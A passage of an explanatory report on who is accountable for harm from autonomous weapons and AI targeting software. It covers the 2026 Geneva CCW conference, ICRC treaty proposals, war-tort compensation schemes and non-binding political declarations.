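| Named officer for each deployment or target list | Yes, from the first day | Only if the officer asked who had checked the site |
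| Recent image required for every fixed site | Yes, whoever signed for the image | Very likely |
| Detailed logs | Yes, for investigators | No, unless someone audited them beforehand |
| Commander signs for shortened reviews | Yes, for the tempo | Possibly |
| Civilian-harm review | Yes, if the reviewer signed | Quite likely |
| Second AI system checking targets | No | Likely, if it used other sources |
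| Notice to Congress within 72 hours, extended to software like Maven | Yes, in private | No |
| Independent inquiry with a fixed date | Yes, in public | Only for later strikes |
| Supplier states what the software doesn't check | Partly | Possibly |
| Supplier's ban on autonomous weapons | No | No |

The rule about recent images gives the best warning because it works even if everybody trusts the database. A reviewer would have had to look at a picture of painted walls and a football pitch. That ten-minute check would hardly have slowed the campaign, and planners could have done it weeks earlier.

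A named officer would have helped less with preventing the attack than with the response to it. If Congress had received a notice by March 3, its members would have known whom to summon before Trump told reporters on March 7 that Iran had carried out the attack. They might still have kept quiet, since the notice would have been secret. Only an inquiry with a fixed publication date would have given the public an answer. Even if the inquiry had been as slow as the Kunduz investigation, its findings would have come out in late September, more than a month before the midterm elections.

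## Would new international rules settle who is responsible?

New international rules could settle who is responsible for some attacks. If a treaty banned certain autonomous weapons, anyone who ordered the launch of one would break the rules by giving the order, whatever the weapon's software did afterwards. No such treaty exists, and when states met in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed only to work for two more years on a text that may never become legally binding.

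### What the Geneva conference decided

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference ran from November 16 to the early hours of November 21. According to Anews, the conference told a group of governmental experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is expected to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

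Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Governments that negotiate usually expect a treaty, whereas experts can develop non-binding guidelines.

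Most countries wanted more. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 95 that supported a treaty at the conference. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, says Russia also dragged out the talks. The site lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, although a Ukrainian drone maker says his country's forces have already used such weapons in combat.

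Supporters could also take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations without Russian or American consent.

### What the experts agreed in September

The experts will build on "elements" that their group adopted by consensus on September 4, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and confirm that international humanitarian law applies to it. They call for control and human judgment in its use, which Italy's delegate said people could exercise "directly or indirectly". They also list ways to reduce risk and keep people responsible.

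The main point about responsibility is that accountability can't pass to a machine. That is true, but it rules out only the machine, which hardly anyone had proposed holding accountable. In the case of the drone that destroyed a country bus, the colonel, the lieutenant and the software company could all agree that the machine isn't to blame and still blame one another. A draft from March also mentioned a "chain of human command and control", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). This suggests that responsibility lies with commanders, but doesn't specify which one.

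An earlier version was more specific about control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the final session, lists what the draft included:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission
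- a way to deactivate the weapon.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that, before the text was adopted, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. References to ethics and to the design and development of weapons were also removed. Norway's delegate said the group had dropped requirements for a person to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

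The loss of traceability probably matters most for accountability. If a weapon is traceable, investigators can connect what it did with the instructions somebody gave it. In Zaporizhzhia they could do this only because the drone's developers had left its computer unencrypted, and the agreed elements wouldn't require anyone to do that.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. If most states read the phrase that way, an officer who ignored it would be held responsible only for acts that existing law forbids.

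### Why states disagree

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to go beyond existing law in two ways that the experts' draft left out. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that otherwise target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

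The ICRC's other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The working paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't change in this way, so the commander's information is less likely to be out of date when the weapon arrives.

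The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, a provision that was in the draft but not in the adopted elements. Stop Killer Robots similarly wants to ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year negotiation, on the grounds that armed forces would otherwise come to depend on the weapons before any rules existed.

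Austria wants a treaty because it worries that each country will interpret the law differently, and New Zealand wants one to create common obligations that last. By August, over 70 states, including 66 CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Norway argued that negotiators could resolve the outstanding questions during the talks, and was willing to combine binding rules with guidelines. The ICRC's delegate, who seemed impatient, stressed that the experts' discussion mandate was over.

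Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law already applies in full. Russia accepts that humans must keep control but thinks each state should decide how. It also says autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from war. Existing law does apply to these weapons, since an attack directed at civilians is illegal whatever carries it out. But it doesn't settle who is responsible when everyone involved made an honest mistake, or when nobody can establish what a drone was set to attack.

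In September the US delegate wanted several more years, with specialist subgroups, to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. This is a reasonable list of unsolved problems, but Ireland's delegate pointed out that the June draft had already covered legal reviews after modification, and that the group lost that provision in its final deliberations. Another two years of talks could end the same way. By November the United States was among the states opposing a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

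India doesn't want rules that stigmatise a new technology or hinder legitimate research, and stresses that countries face different threats. Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but thinks a premature treaty would have little effect if the states that make and use the weapons stayed out.

The history of landmines partly supports Singapore's position. In 1996 CCW members could agree only on tighter limits, so a group of states left the consensus process and wrote the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Over 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China didn't, and five European members near Russia have since withdrawn. Still, the convention made its members answerable for their own mines and forbade them to help anyone else use such weapons. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons couldn't stop Russia from using an autonomous drone, but it could make it unlawful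 for members to supply the targeting software.

### When the launch itself breaks the rules

According to reports from Bakhmut, Ukrainian forces sent quadcopters to hunt soldiers. If the reports are right, and if Russia and Ukraine had both joined a protocol containing everything the ICRC wants, the launch itself would have broken it. Nobody would need video showing whether a soldier had his hands up to establish that violation.

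The attack in Zaporizhzhia would also be easier to judge. Propane tanks at a petrol station aren't military by nature, so sending an autonomous drone to find and destroy them would be unlawful under the protocol. Russia could argue under existing law that the Ukrainian army bought fuel there, but the protocol would make that argument irrelevant. It also wouldn't matter whether the software chose the target badly or the drone flew badly.

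The case of the country bus remains difficult even under the ICRC's rules. The drone was looking for military lorries, and those rules would still allow a commander to send it to find them. If the colonel chose the area carefully and the software had done well in tests, the launch was legal and the passengers died by mistake.

A ban on unpredictable weapons might help settle who is responsible in the bus case, depending on how negotiators write it. Almost any weapon is unpredictable to some extent, so an army could claim that its own was predictable enough. A narrower rule might forbid using a weapon in conditions where nobody has tested it. If nobody had tested the software on snowy country roads and the colonel sent the weapon to one in January, investigators could compare the test report with his order. They wouldn't need an engineer to explain why the software mislabelled the bus.

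Dropping the ban on unpredictable weapons from the elements doesn't make those weapons lawful. Brazil's delegate said the ban reflected existing law, which already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. A treaty would still be useful for applying that general rule to software and specifying what evidence an army must have before a launch.

Treaties mainly bind states, so a new one would not automatically make the launch a crime for which the colonel could go to prison. Whether it did would depend on its penal clause. The Ottawa Convention requires its members to punish people under their control who do anything it prohibits, including using a mine. The CCW's amended mines protocol specifically requires penal sanctions only for people who break it and *wilfully* kill or seriously injure civilians. A new protocol that copied the CCW wording would bring back the problem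 of intent, while the Ottawa wording would let a prosecutor concentrate on the decision to launch.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also complains that the experts' text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems, and wants liability for them as well as enforceable duties for states. A treaty could require its members to make companies liable under national law, but a court would still need jurisdiction over the manufacturer, which it usually wouldn't have if the manufacturer supplied an enemy.

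### How would anyone check?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval before attacking, and a software update can change that. A ban on targeting people is further complicated because an army may want software that recognises people in order to avoid them, and the code for this could be almost identical to the code for attacking them.

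Most checking would happen after an attack. Investigators would look at the wreckage, the software if they could read it, and the mission instructions if the army handed them over. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectorate like the one that visits chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A protocol could make up for some of this by changing who has to prove what. Suppose investigators find a drone with no receiver near a bombed shop, and the army that launched it says it flew to fixed coordinates. Normally the accuser must show that software chose the target. If the protocol required armies to keep each mission file and give it to a neutral body after a credible accusation, a refusal could count against them. Armies would resist sharing files during a war, although the neutral body could keep them secret until the war ended. An army could also forge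 a file, but the forged file would have to match the wreckage.

### Software that only proposes targets

A treaty along these lines probably wouldn't cover the Maven Smart System. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from last December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. When software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the officer has intervened. The treaty would therefore not have covered the strike on the school in Minab, even if the United States had joined.

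This also gives armies an easy way to avoid the rules. A swarm of drones might find vehicles and send each image to an operator, who has two seconds to press a button. If pressing the button counts as intervention, the swarm isn't an autonomous weapon system, although the operator contributes very little. Negotiators could close this gap by saying that a person intervenes only if they have the information and time to refuse. They would then have to agree on how much time is enough, and the states that resisted detailed language on control in September would probably resist this too.

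Extending the treaty to all targeting software would cause different problems, because software that sorts photographs, plans routes or translates intercepted messages can also affect who gets attacked. A duty to check the evidence behind each target, whatever software was used to identify it, would be easier to define and would have helped the children in Minab more than a definition of autonomy.

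### Paying without proving a crime

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having intended it or been reckless, so no one could be convicted. She proposed treating such violations as torts, which are civil wrongs for which victims can claim compensation, and holding the state that used the weapon liable even if no individual had committed a crime. In a 2022 article with the same main title, she extended the idea to all weapons and to civilian harm from *lawful* attacks.

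Diego Mauri's chapter "Killer Pays", in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024), also concerns the liability of states that use autonomous weapons. The title echoes "polluter pays", the principle in environmental law that those who cause pollution should bear its costs.

States have accepted a similar rule for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

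This kind of liability would make the case much simpler for the bus passengers' families. They would have to show that the drone belonged to the army and killed their relatives, but not what the colonel knew. Crootof's later version is also easier to prove than a scheme limited to autonomous weapons, where families would first have to show that the drone had chosen its own target, which may be the hardest fact to establish. A limited scheme would also treat victims oddly. A family whose house was destroyed by an autonomous drone would be paid, while neighbours hit by an ordinary shell would get nothing, and this might encourage an army to use shells instead.

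Compensation claims need a body to decide them. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Claimants didn't have to prove individual war crimes. But Iraq had lost the war, and the UN Security Council imposed the scheme on it. A commission that Ethiopia and Eritrea set up by agreement awarded each of them well over $100 million in 2009, and neither has paid. In April 2024, a register under the Council of Europe opened to claims for damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It now accepts claims for deaths, so the families in Zaporizhzhia can file one without waiting for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia has not agreed to pay.

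Whether such payments would deter anyone depends on their size. Suppose a drone mistakenly attacks a civilian vehicle once in 80 flights and kills two people each time. The American settlement over Flight 655 came to about $250,000 for each Iranian victim. At that rate, the expected cost is 2 × $250,000 ÷ 80, or $6,250 per flight. Software that halved the error rate would save $3,125 per flight, so an army would come out ahead if the software cost $2,000 per flight. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States paid about $6,000 for each death. At the Kunduz rate, the same software would save only $75 per flight, and an army that cared only about costs wouldn't buy it.

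Critics can fairly say that this puts a price on killing. At the Flight 655 rate, the United States would have paid about $39 million for the deaths in Minab, roughly the price of 20 Tomahawk missiles at $2 million each. A government at war would hardly notice that amount. The money would also come from taxpayers, unless the law required the defence ministry to pay from its own budget, which would give officials a stronger reason to care.

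Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, just as a drunk driver can both go to prison and pay damages. This deals with the worry that states could buy their way out of prosecution, but a government might still pay quickly to avoid awkward questions. A commission could reduce that risk by publishing findings of fact even when the state had offered to settle, so that a father in Minab would get an explanation as well as compensation.

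The bigger obstacle is getting states to consent. A state that expects to fight abroad would be agreeing to pay its enemies' civilians, possibly while those enemies paid nothing to its own. It would also worry about inflated claims and opponents who hide among civilians. Insisting on named victims, as Airwars did in Minab, would help limit inflated claims. An opponent who deliberately hid launchers beside a school could be required to pay part of the compensation, but a commission would have to set that share using evidence from both sides that it couldn't easily check.

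### Declarations that bind nobody

Governments have found it easier to sign statements of principle than to agree on a treaty. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It says senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and armed forces should train people to recognise automation bias. Unlike the treaty drafts, it expressly covers decision-support systems, perhaps because it places no legal obligations on governments.

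Other statements have had mixed support. The Netherlands held the first of a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The UN General Assembly has reaffirmed the existing rule that no one may use a weapon that can't comply with international humanitarian law.

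A declaration doesn't give victims a claim they can take to court themselves, but it can be useful in an argument about precautions. If a government has publicly promised to train its officers to guard against automation bias, it will have trouble claiming later that the training wasn't feasible. Legislators and journalists can also ask whether the government kept its promise, although it can decline to answer.

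| | Who would be answerable? | What must someone prove? | Who must consent? | Software like Maven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol banning certain autonomous weapons | The state that used one, and individuals if national law makes its use a crime | That the weapon was of a banned kind and that the state's forces launched it | All CCW members must let it through, then each state decides whether to join; a treaty made elsewhere needs only those who join | Probably not |
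| War torts, 2016 version | The state that used the autonomous weapon | A serious violation of the law of war, but no individual's intent | The state that would pay, unless the Security Council imposes it | No |
| War torts, 2022 version | The state whose forces caused the harm | That its forces harmed civilians, lawfully or not | The state that would pay, unless the Security Council imposes it | Yes |
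| Political declaration | The government, to its own public and to other governments | Nothing in court | Each state that endorses it | Yes, under the 2023 declaration |
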